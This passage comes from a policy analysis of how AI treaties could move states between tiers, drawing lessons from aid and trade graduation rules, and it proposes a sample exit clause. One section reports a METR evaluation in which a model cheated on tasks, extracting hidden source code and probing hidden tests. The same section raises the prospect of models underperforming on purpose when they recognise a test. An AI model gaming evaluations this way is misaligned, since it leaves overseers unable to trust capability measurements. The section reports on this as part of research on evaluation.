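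Returning to the EU's standard GSP should be simpler, because countries of lower-middle income or below qualify without applying. A country that graduated on income and later fell back to lower-middle income would meet the income condition again at the Commission's next yearly review. It would still be ineligible if it had signed a trade agreement with the EU in the meantime. In the American scheme the President chooses the beneficiaries, so a country's return depends on his decision even if its income has collapsed.

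## Tiers and capability thresholds in AI rules so far

AI governance has no comparable history of exits and returns. No treaty that sorts countries into tiers by AI capability is in force, and the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, does not rank its parties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it and that international discussions were at an early stage. Researchers have written several other proposals. The closest examples among existing rules are an American export rule that divided the world into three groups and an EU threshold for AI models.

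### Two kinds of tier

IDA, the LDC list and the GSP schemes all create benefit tiers, groups of states that receive help or carry lighter duties. A state loses these advantages when it leaves the tier, so its government has a reason to look less advanced than it is or to ask for more time. An AI agreement could also create a restricted tier, a group of states that may not have a technology or carry out an activity that is open to other parties to the agreement. Leaving that tier would lift the restriction, so a government would have a reason to claim that it is ready before it actually is.

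A government could have reason to understate some of its capabilities and exaggerate others. Suppose a country gets subsidised computing time because it has no advanced AI developer of its own, but is barred from importing advanced chips because it has no regulator to supervise their use. Its government would want to report a weak AI industry to keep the subsidy and a strong regulator to get the chips. Inspectors would have to check for both kinds of misreporting.

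### How states would change tier under the main proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

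Countries outside the coalition would effectively form a restricted tier, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. A country would leave this tier by joining the coalition and accepting monitoring, whatever its level of AI capability. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or later withdraw.

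A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still act against it, by force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A country that joined with a large stock of chips and then withdrew would therefore be worse off than if it had never joined.

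The coalition also has an upper level, the Executive Council, whose members alone could veto its decisions. The United States and China would hold the first two seats, and other parties would have to negotiate for any further seats. Scher and colleagues expect the candidates to be states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Without a published criterion, a state that wants a seat has a reason to build up its AI industry before the talks, which would work against the treaty's purpose.

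No member could earn the right to train larger models than the others. The limits would eventually loosen for everyone together, for example once researchers had shown over years that they could solve the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human interests. The coalition's technical head could immediately change a threshold for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, but the Council would have to approve any longer change. Members would hold a review conference every three years, the same interval as the UN's review of the LDC list, but it would examine how the agreement was working rather than each member's position. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, likewise proposed a worldwide moratorium.

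In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a package with both kinds of tier. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The states that stand to gain most from advanced AI would have to contribute to the benefits, which would go mainly to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among options such as subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity set aside for them, help building their own capacity, and cash.

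Most states willing to accept the commitments could leave the restricted group by joining, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to chips and software. O'Keefe gives no rule for when a recipient becomes rich enough, or good enough at AI, to start contributing. He does worry about a recipient that defects and keeps the computers or models it was given. A similar problem would arise with a recipient that broke no rules but outgrew the scheme. A lender can stop lending to a graduate, but a country that has received a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) will still have them after it leaves.

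*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers the clearest exit from a restricted tier. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. This is closer to GSP+, where countries qualify partly by adopting and carrying out conventions, than to graduation from IDA, because certification would depend on a country's regulation and not its income.

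A third group of researchers works mainly on benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Clare, Manning, Dennis and others, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and social benefits of AI. It distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. The paper compares these approaches and does not draft an agreement, but the choice among them would affect how a country could leave. Chips are hard to recover once a country has them. Access to a model on the developer's servers could end in a day, so an agreement would need a notice period to avoid a cliff effect. Payments from profits would be the easiest to reduce gradually, much as IDA tightens its loan terms in steps.

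Demand for such schemes is likely to grow. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people, especially in poorer countries, may not get meaningful access to AI's benefits.

The table sorts the main proposals by what a state would gain or lose when it moved.

| Proposal | Group | Kind of tier | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Non-members | Restricted | Joins and accepts monitoring |
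| O'Keefe | Non-members | Restricted | Joins and regulates its own AI industry |
| O'Keefe | Members that receive benefits | Benefit | Expulsion for breaking the rules; no rule for success |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States without certified regulation | Restricted | An international agency certifies its regulation |

A state leaves any restricted tier because of its conduct or commitments. A rise in capability does not move a state between groups under any of these rules, even though capability is the reason for the restrictions.

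### The American AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to putting country tiers into practice. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and the weights of some powerful models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, and capped exports to about 120 other countries. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy the chips.

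Countries in the middle group could receive chips up to a cap. According to a White House fact sheet, a government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also gave individual firms a way to get more chips, by adding licence exceptions and updating an existing scheme under which BIS approves particular data centre operators in advance. Both routes gave a country more chips but left it in the middle group, and only the US government could add to the list of 18.

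The rule never took full effect. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS argued that it would have held back American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The administration had already signalled that it wanted a simpler framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

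In the following months the United States negotiated with governments individually. In July CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised it to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. The amount of computing power they could have would therefore depend on how fast the United States was building.

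The rule lasted only four months and BIS never enforced it, so it provides no evidence on whether countries would have moved up a tier. It shows how easily one government can abolish tiers that it created alone. The other countries, including the 18 that benefited from the rule, had no vote on their tier and no way to keep the rule in place.

### The EU threshold for models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a capability threshold with a procedure for challenging it, but the Act classifies models rather than states. American and Chinese models trained with the same amount of computing fall into the same class if their developers offer them in the EU.

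Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, has capabilities serious enough to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer would therefore gain by leaving the class, as a state would by leaving a restricted tier.

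Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk despite the amount of computing. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

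The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, the same instrument it uses to remove a country from the EU's tariff preferences. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

The EU's 10^25 threshold already leaves out some strong models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they describe as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train. That is less than half the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model. By the same estimate, the training run was four times the size above which the MIRI draft would ban training.

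Even with a perfect classification of models, an agreement would still need a way to classify states. A state could count as advanced because a company based there has built a leading model, because it hosts large data centres, or because its firms and ministries use the best models from abroad. These criteria can identify different countries as advanced. Developers have also released the weights of many strong models, so a state can have considerable AI capability without having trained a model.

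### How capability scores depend on the test

If an agreement based its tiers directly on capability, somebody would have to measure it. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

The model often cheated, by METR's definition. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways.

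| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If an agreement moved a state to a stricter tier when its best model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week, the same test runs could put the state on either side of the line, depending on the scoring rule. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR's tests also become unreliable at the top of the range, where a treaty would probably draw its line, because only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

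METR also depended on the company it was assessing. OpenAI supplied the access and had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This dependence would matter more in a benefit tier, because a government that gained from a low score could limit the inspectors' access or choose test conditions that lowered the score. Governments that compile the income figures deciding their own access to IDA have the same conflict of interest. AI adds a further difficulty, because METR found that the model often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, and a later model that recognised a test might perform worse on purpose.

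Scores can vary as much without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one set-up and 99.9 per cent on another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The set-ups differed in what information the model retained. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second used OpenAI's own tools, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts made an even larger difference on the standard test. Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no extra reasoning, 17.5 per cent at the low setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum.

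Both headline results are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies, and the developer's set-up to see how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A treaty would have to choose between them. The standard set-up treats every country's models alike but can badly underestimate what a model does in practice. The developer's set-up is more realistic, but it also measures the tools, which the developer controls.

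Developers already know how much test settings can affect a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's own. OpenAI wanted the higher score, whereas a state that would lose benefits for being too capable would prefer the lower score from the official set-up, and could truthfully call that set-up standard.

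Tests also become outdated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that AI systems reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which the scores no longer distinguish between them. Their statistical model puts many tests and AI systems on a single scale, so researchers can compare systems that never took the same test. A treaty could use such a scale to keep one threshold for a long time while the tests changed. Its parties would still have to choose a set-up and scoring rule, because those choices affect the scores that go into the model.

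### Training compute as a substitute

The EU and Scher and colleagues base their thresholds on training compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A count of operations is also harder to dispute than a test score. Scher and colleagues still had to specify how to count operations of different numerical precision and set a separate limit for further training of existing models.

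A compute threshold becomes less reliable as developers find ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1×10^24, in two years.

The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate by including a slower and a faster one.

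| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5×10^24 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 1.1×10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 times | 4×10^23 | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |

The last column matters because 10^22 operations are within reach of a small company. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, could do that much in about a week. If efficiency kept tripling, a small firm in the early 2030s could use its own machines to train the equal of a model that was at the EU's threshold in 2026. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction they admit is controversial.

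Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A threshold that officials review every year could become out of date between reviews.

A fixed compute threshold would become outdated far faster than IDA's income cut-off has. With efficiency tripling each year, a model trained two years from now just under a limit of 10^25 operations would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute today.

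Officials could lower the threshold to keep the capability constant or raise it to keep pace with the leaders. IDA's cut-off involves the same choice between a fixed and a relative standard. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute used to train the leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Suppose two agreements both start with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and one ties it to a fixed level of capability while the other ties it to a fixed share of the largest training runs. If efficiency triples and the largest runs grow 4.5-fold each year, after two years the first threshold would be about 1.1×10^24 and the second about 2×10^26, roughly 180 times higher. A state whose best model took 10^25 operations to train would then be well above the first threshold and far below the second.

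## Which lessons carry over to an AI agreement

A treaty's drafters could get the threshold right and still have an exit rule that fails, because much of what went wrong in aid and trade had little to do with where officials drew the line. The case for copying graduation into an AI agreement rests on five premises:

1. Exit rules do move out the countries that meet the criteria.
2. States accept a lower tier more readily if they have a real prospect of leaving it.
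3. Officials can measure AI capability well enough for it to serve as income does.
4. The states that control exit have no strong reason to block it.
5. Officials can undo a mistaken exit.

If exit rules don't work, or nobody can measure capability, graduation is impractical. If the prospect of leaving doesn't change how states feel about a lower tier, graduation might work but would do little to persuade them to join. If the leading states would block exits, or could not reverse a bad one, they would have good reason to refuse the rule or break it.

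### Rules that move countries out

Exit rules have moved countries out. IDA had 46 graduations by 2023, Indonesia is losing its EU preferences, and Laos left the LDC list on the date the General Assembly had set five years earlier.

The schemes have not emptied as a result. According to Mathiasen and colleagues, the number of countries eligible for IDA rose from 70 in 2020 to 78. The World Bank projected in 2023 that countries with 9.5 per cent of the population IDA then served would probably graduate by 2034, but that population growth in the remaining countries would more than offset their exit. Nepal first met the UN's graduation criteria in 2015. In 2018 the UN's experts put off recommending its exit because of the 2015 earthquake and later disasters, according to Republic World's *UNGA graduates Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal from Least Developed Country category* (2021). Nepal got five years'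 notice in 2021 and three more years in 2026, so it will leave in 2029, fourteen years after it first qualified.

Indonesia is losing its EU trade preferences even though it was one of the heaviest users of the scheme. It is a good counterexample to the stronger sceptical argument that the rules only confirm exits countries were ready to make anyway. The EU's rule works because exit happens unless somebody stops it.

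The UN also makes exit the default once the Assembly has set a date, but a default binds only if it is hard to change, and the Assembly can easily move the date. It postponed Bangladesh's exit by a voice vote, according to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026), a bdnews24 report, in a session chaired by Bangladesh's own foreign minister as Assembly president.

Late exits would matter more in AI than in trade. A few extra years of tariff preferences do limited harm, but if training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computing needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 during a three-year delay.

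### Whether a way out makes a lower tier acceptable

There is little direct evidence on how an exit route affects states' willingness to join an agreement. A good test would compare their willingness to join the same agreement with and without one, but research on aid and trade does not seem to include such a test.

Research on status offers indirect evidence about how states might respond to tiers. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) argues that the wish to regain great-power status has shaped Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the end of the Cold War. It relies on social identity theory, which holds that groups strive for a distinctive and positive identity. Under that theory, people who can move into a higher-status group tend to adopt its standards and try to join it, while people who cannot are more likely to compete with it. If states behaved the same way, an upper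 tier that others could enter would encourage them to meet its standards.

Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticises this kind of reasoning for applying findings about individuals to states as if states were single persons. In Bangladesh, for example, diplomats might have enjoyed the prestige of leaving the LDC list, but clothing manufacturers would have borne the cost, and they got the delay they wanted.

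In benefit tiers, status seems to matter less than money. Bangladesh and Nepal lobbied to keep the label "least developed". Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports that both insisted they were still committed to leaving, so they do care somewhat how staying looks. But members accept such a tier for its benefits. The prospect of exit probably matters more to the governments that pay, because they can tell their taxpayers that the help is temporary.

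The premise is more plausible for a restricted tier, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a difficult case for it. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. No other member can move up to that tier, yet almost every state has joined. A defender of the premise could reply that the treaty offers its lower tier help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. They could also point out that India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, has never joined.

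The nearest evidence from AI is the American chip rule of 2025, which gave governments no way onto the list of 18 favoured countries. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it argued that second-tier status would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. But it was justifying the repeal of its predecessor's policy, and those countries might have resented the caps just as much if they could have earned their way out. A way out of a restricted tier probably helps, but drafters should not count on it to win over states that object to the tier itself.

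### Measuring capability as statisticians measure income

Income figures have been open to manipulation, even though they look solid next to AI test scores, which vary widely with the scoring rule and the set-up. *Does it pay to be poor?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2017) looked for signs that governments had understated their income to keep access to IDA. It used both the figures in old printed editions of the World Bank's Atlas, which statisticians had revised relatively little, and the heavily revised figures now available for download.

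In the older figures, incomes around IDA's threshold formed a pattern consistent with understatement, but only among countries that depended on aid. The pattern is absent from the revised data. The result was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries, so a handful of governments may account for it. Galiani and colleagues found no bunching below the line, and both findings can be right if later revisions removed the bunching. But IDA had to make its decisions using the figures available at the time, so later corrections could not help it.

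Aid agencies have managed with imperfect income data, and a treaty could perhaps manage with imperfect AI scores, but the errors in AI scores can be much larger. Jordan moved up an income class because its statisticians had underestimated its economy by about a tenth. METR's estimates of the length of task a single AI model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. AI capability is also easier to conceal, because a developer can keep its best model to itself, while a government cannot hide its whole economy from its trading partners and lenders.

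Income also has the advantage that the World Bank calculates it for every country by a published formula, and governments mostly accept the result even when it costs them money. An AI agreement would need a body with similar standing before capability scores could decide a country's tier. Until then, capability could be one indicator among several, alongside things inspectors can physically check, such as the number of chips in a country and the electricity its data centres use.

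### Who gains when a state leaves

Aid donors usually gain when a country graduates. Their pledges to IDA peaked more than fifteen years ago, and other funds are also struggling to raise money. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, raised $12.6 billion of the $18 billion it sought in its latest round, according to Mathiasen and colleagues. A country that graduates leaves more money for the remaining recipients and may eventually become a donor. The World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific and IDA* (2024) counts seven East Asian countries that have left IDA, five of which, including China and Indonesia, now donate to it.

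Donors have an interest in countries leaving IDA, but exits still run late, partly because IDA values the repayments from its stronger borrowers. Donors do not hold back countries that want to leave, and exits usually stall because a country would rather stay and nobody pushes it to go.

A benefit tier in an AI agreement would probably work in a similar way if the benefits were expensive, because states that paid for other countries' computing time would want recipients to graduate. Access to a model on the developer's servers costs the provider less and gives it influence over the recipient, so the provider might be happy to continue it indefinitely.

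The leading states would lose some of their advantage each time another state moved up from a restricted tier. CNAS wanted safeguards on data centres in the Gulf to prevent that loss. Leading states can also benefit from letting others move up, for example through chip sales and closer alliances. But those benefits are a reason to make deals with chosen partners, as the United States did after it scrapped the chip rule, and not a reason to accept a rule that releases every country that qualifies.

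It could still promise to honour such a rule, but the promise's credibility would depend partly on how valuable its reputation is. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how members of an agreement would think about ending it. The scenario assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some outside states keep a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. If AI made a leading state nearly self-sufficient, it would lose little by breaking its word.

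The rules can reduce this problem but not remove it. An independent agency could decide on exits, and its decisions could take effect unless a large majority of members objected, much as the European Commission's delegated acts do. A leading state could then not block a rival's exit by staying silent or voting alone, but it could still withdraw from the agreement or stop its companies from selling to that rival.

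### Undoing a mistaken exit

IDA has readmitted more than a quarter of its graduates, and development lenders generally recover well from their mistakes. Mathiasen and colleagues cite forty years of the lenders' pooled records, in which the average default rate was 0.77 per cent. The lenders eventually recovered all overdue principal and interest, losing only what it cost them to wait. If the IBRD takes on a borrower too early, it will probably get its money back.

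Exit from a benefit tier in an AI agreement would also be reversible, because the providers could resume their help. The state might suffer in the meantime, as Sri Lanka did, but it could still return. Exit from a restricted tier would be harder to reverse, because the state would have received technology that it could not have before.

| What the state receives | Can the providers take it back? |
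|---|---|
| Access to a model on the developer's servers | Yes, within a day |
| Computing time in a data centre abroad | Yes, when the contract ends or sooner |
| Chips | Partly, if inspectors can find and disable them |
| Model weights | No, because copies cost almost nothing |
| Know-how | No |

Chips go out of date, but that solves only part of the problem. It reassures a state worried about losing its lead, but not one worried that a particular capability, such as help with making weapons, will spread. Suppose a state's chips can carry out one-tenth as much computing as the largest training run. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in three years the same chips will manage only about one nine-hundredth of the largest run's computing. But if training efficiency triples each year, those chips will also be able to train models that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the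 start.

A mistaken exit could also bring down the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a covert superintelligence project may weigh the risk of letting it continue against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A state that graduated too early and then misused its new freedom could force other leaders into the same choice.

IDA moves countries out in steps ordered by how expensive the loans are. Steps would also be useful for leaving a restricted AI tier, but they should be ordered by how easily members could reverse them. Access to models would come first, then computing abroad, then chips under inspection, and weights last or never.

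### Understating capability or racing for it

A state that loses benefits by becoming more capable has a reason to look less capable than it is. The old income figures suggest that some aid-dependent governments may have understated their income, even though this is difficult to do for an entire economy. Understating AI capability might be as simple as asking a national laboratory to withhold its results or to train its model in a neighbouring country. The incentive can also slow real progress, as market-share limits in trade schemes probably do. A government might hold back a domestic AI company if one successful model would make the country's universities lose their free computing.

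In a restricted tier, a capability test would reward states for breaking the rules. If the agreement limited large training runs but exempted any state that had built a sufficiently powerful model, a government that wanted the exemption would have to break the limit first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this problem with a 1967 cut-off date, so a state that builds a bomb today does not become a recognised nuclear power.

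A better test for a restricted tier is whether a state can handle the technology safely and keeps its commitments. The state would have to protect model weights against theft, test dangerous models, let inspectors in and report accidents. Governments could compete to meet these standards without making anyone less safe.

A government can have excellent rules on paper and ignore them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, shows what a test of conduct might measure and where it could go wrong. One scale grades cross-border enforcement. A country gets the top grade if it has arrangements for mutual recognition, cooperation, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. It gets the next grade if it has cross-border investigations and adjudication, backed by mechanisms for disputes or market access. Another scale covers participation, such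 as membership of specialist bodies, joint evaluations, signed statements and whether the country has hosted an AI summit since 2024.

Assessors can check most of this from membership lists, meeting documents and published statements, so the results take little work to produce and are hard to falsify. But a government can host a summit without inspecting any data centres. For an exit decision, the agency would need evidence of what the government does in practice, such as inspection reports, security tests and its response to past accidents. The EU has moved GSP+ in this direction with its new implementation plans and monitoring.

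Conduct tests also give politicians more discretion than numerical thresholds do, as India found when the United States withdrew its trade preferences. This is another reason to have an agency with published standards judge conduct.

Some limits should have no individual exit. If it is dangerous for anyone to train a superintelligent system, a well-run state should not get an exemption for good behaviour. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to bind every member until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke observes that most proposals to limit AI expect the agreement to end eventually, because broad restrictions mean giving up some of the technology's benefits. Individual exits make more sense for restrictions that exist because some states cannot yet protect or supervise a technology that others already use.

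### An exit clause for a benefit tier

Graduation carries over most easily to a tier that gives its members benefits, so a sample clause for such a tier is a fair test of what drafters could learn from aid and trade. Suppose an agreement gives its less advanced members free computing time, cheap access to leading models and help with training staff. An independent agency reviews every member once a year, using three indicators. Percentages in the clause are relative to the frontier average, which is the mean of the five highest-scoring members. The numbers in the clause and in the example after it are invented.

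| Indicator | Passes the exit test | Return level |
|---|---|---|
| Computing: AI computing capacity per head that the country's own firms, universities and public bodies can use | 30% or more | Below 20% |
| Models: how far the best model from a domestic developer trails the world's best | 12 months or less | None |
| Use: share of workers who use AI in their jobs | 60% or more | Below 45% |

The clause has eight provisions:

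1. A state meets the exit criteria if it passes on use and on at least one other indicator.
2. If a state withholds data, the agency treats that indicator as passed.
3. A state that meets the criteria at two successive reviews receives an exit date. Members do not vote on it.
4. The state keeps its full benefits during two years' notice.
5. After the notice, it receives two-thirds of its benefits for a year and one-third for another year. Other members may not use its approaching exit as a reason to cut their own AI aid before then.
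6. The agency may postpone the exit once, by up to a year, if an event outside the government's control has cut an indicator by at least a fifth. Unfinished preparations and changes of government do not count.
7. If use and computing both fall below their return levels at two successive reviews, the agency cancels the exit.
8. A state that has left returns within three months if both fall below those levels. If a sudden shock does less damage than that, the agency may grant a year of emergency benefits.

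The compulsory use indicator matters most for countries that host large data centres but have little else, because it keeps them from losing benefits just because they have data centres. The model indicator is optional because many rich countries have no leading AI developer, and they should not keep their benefits for that reason.

The notice period is shorter than the UN's because AI changes faster than tariffs, and a five-year plan for replacing computing grants would probably be out of date before it ended. The gradual withdrawal follows IDA's loan terms and British trade policy. After its three-year British extension ends, for example, Bangladesh can move to a less generous level called Enhanced Preferences, according to Textalks' *UN Extends Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation to 2029* (2026).

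The strict limit on delay responds to what happened at the UN. The 2021 resolution did not rule out a further extension, as The Nation Thailand's *Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal graduate from least developed country category* (2021) reported, so firms in Bangladesh had some reason to expect one. When Bangladesh eventually wrote to the UN, it cited both external shocks and problems in its own banks, according to Prothom Alo. A clause that counts only external events, and only when the agency can see the damage in an indicator, would make the agency separate the two.

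### One state's path through the clause

Corland is a hypothetical member that receives computing time worth $90 million a year.

| Year | Computing | Models | Use | Result | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20 months | 52% | Passes nothing | Full |
| 2 | 34% | 19 months | 55% | Passes on computing only | Full |
| 3 | 33% | 17 months | 62% | Meets the criteria | Full |
| 4 | 35% | 16 months | 64% | Meets them again; notice starts | Full |
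| 5 | 18% | 18 months | 56% | Earthquake; one-year delay | Full |
| 6 | 28% | 17 months | 61% | Notice continues | Full |
| 7 | 36% | 15 months | 66% | Notice ends | Full |
| 8 | 38% | 14 months | 68% | First reduction | Two-thirds |
| 9 | 39% | 13 months | 70% | Second reduction | One-third |
| 10 | 41% | 12 months | 71% | Outside the tier | None |

In Year 2 a large data centre opens and lifts Corland's computing above the threshold. Corland's workers still use AI much less than workers in the leading countries, so its status does not change. By Year 3 their use has caught up and Corland meets both tests, and it meets them again in Year 4.

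Because the threshold moves with the frontier, Corland has to catch up with the leaders to pass. Suppose the frontier average for computing is 100 units per person in Year 1 and doubles every year. Under a fixed threshold of 30 units, Corland would have counted as advanced in Year 2, when it had 68 units. By Year 4 even a country stuck at 5 per cent of the frontier would have passed, with 40 units, so the tier would have emptied even if no country had gained on the leaders.

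An earthquake in Year 5 destroys part of the power grid and almost halves Corland's computing. The government asks for three more years, citing the earthquake, a recent change of government and its unfinished plan to buy computing commercially. The agency accepts only the earthquake as a reason and grants one year, which costs the paying states $90 million instead of the $270 million that three years would have cost. It does not cancel the exit, because only computing has fallen below its return level. By Year 7 Corland has recovered.

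If the earthquake had struck in Year 11, after Corland left the tier, Corland would have qualified for a year of emergency benefits without rejoining. A longer collapse that took both indicators below their return levels would have returned it to the tier within three months. It would not have had to default on its debts first, as Sri Lanka had by the time IDA readmitted it.

Corland's government might also have tried to avoid the test by cancelling the Year 3 survey of AI use. The agency would then have counted that indicator as passed, and the exit date would have been the same.

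The table matches each feature to the failure it is meant to prevent.

| Feature | Known failure |
|---|---|
| Several indicators, with use compulsory | Oil income alone took Equatorial Guinea off the LDC list while its health and education scores fell short |
| Two successive reviews | A single exceptional year can cost a country its American preference on a product |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | IDA's cut-off fell from 17.4 to 10.3 per cent of average world income |
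| Withheld data count as a pass | A gap country can put off its credit assessment by never asking for one |
| Notice and gradual withdrawal | Exports fell by nearly 35 per cent after the EU withdrew preferences without warning |
| Limit on other members' cuts | Aid from other donors fell sharply after countries crossed IDA's line |
| One short delay, for external shocks only | The UN took Bangladesh's change of government into account, though its framework does not recognise that as a ground for delay |
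| Return levels and emergency benefits | A country in crisis can find it much harder to rejoin the LDC list than to stay on it |

The clause would not remove every incentive to cheat, because each year in the tier is worth $90 million to Corland. A government that wanted to look less advanced could still influence how a survey defines AI use, so the agency would do better to run the same survey itself in every country.

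The paying states could also distort the results, which is hardly a risk with income tests. Their scores set the frontier average, so they could move recipients out sooner by understating their own progress. If the five leaders under-reported their AI use by a tenth, Corland's Year 2 figure would rise from 55 to 61 per cent. Corland would meet the criteria a year early, and the paying states would save $90 million. The agency would therefore have to check the leading states at least as carefully as the recipients, and the leading states are the most likely to object to inspectors.

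Members could also rewrite the clause when an exit became inconvenient, much as the General Assembly moved Bangladesh's date. An agreement could require a large majority for any change and bar changes from applying to exits already under way. Paying states and firms in recipient countries would then have a date they could plan around, but only if governments were willing to give up the power to make exceptions for friendly states.
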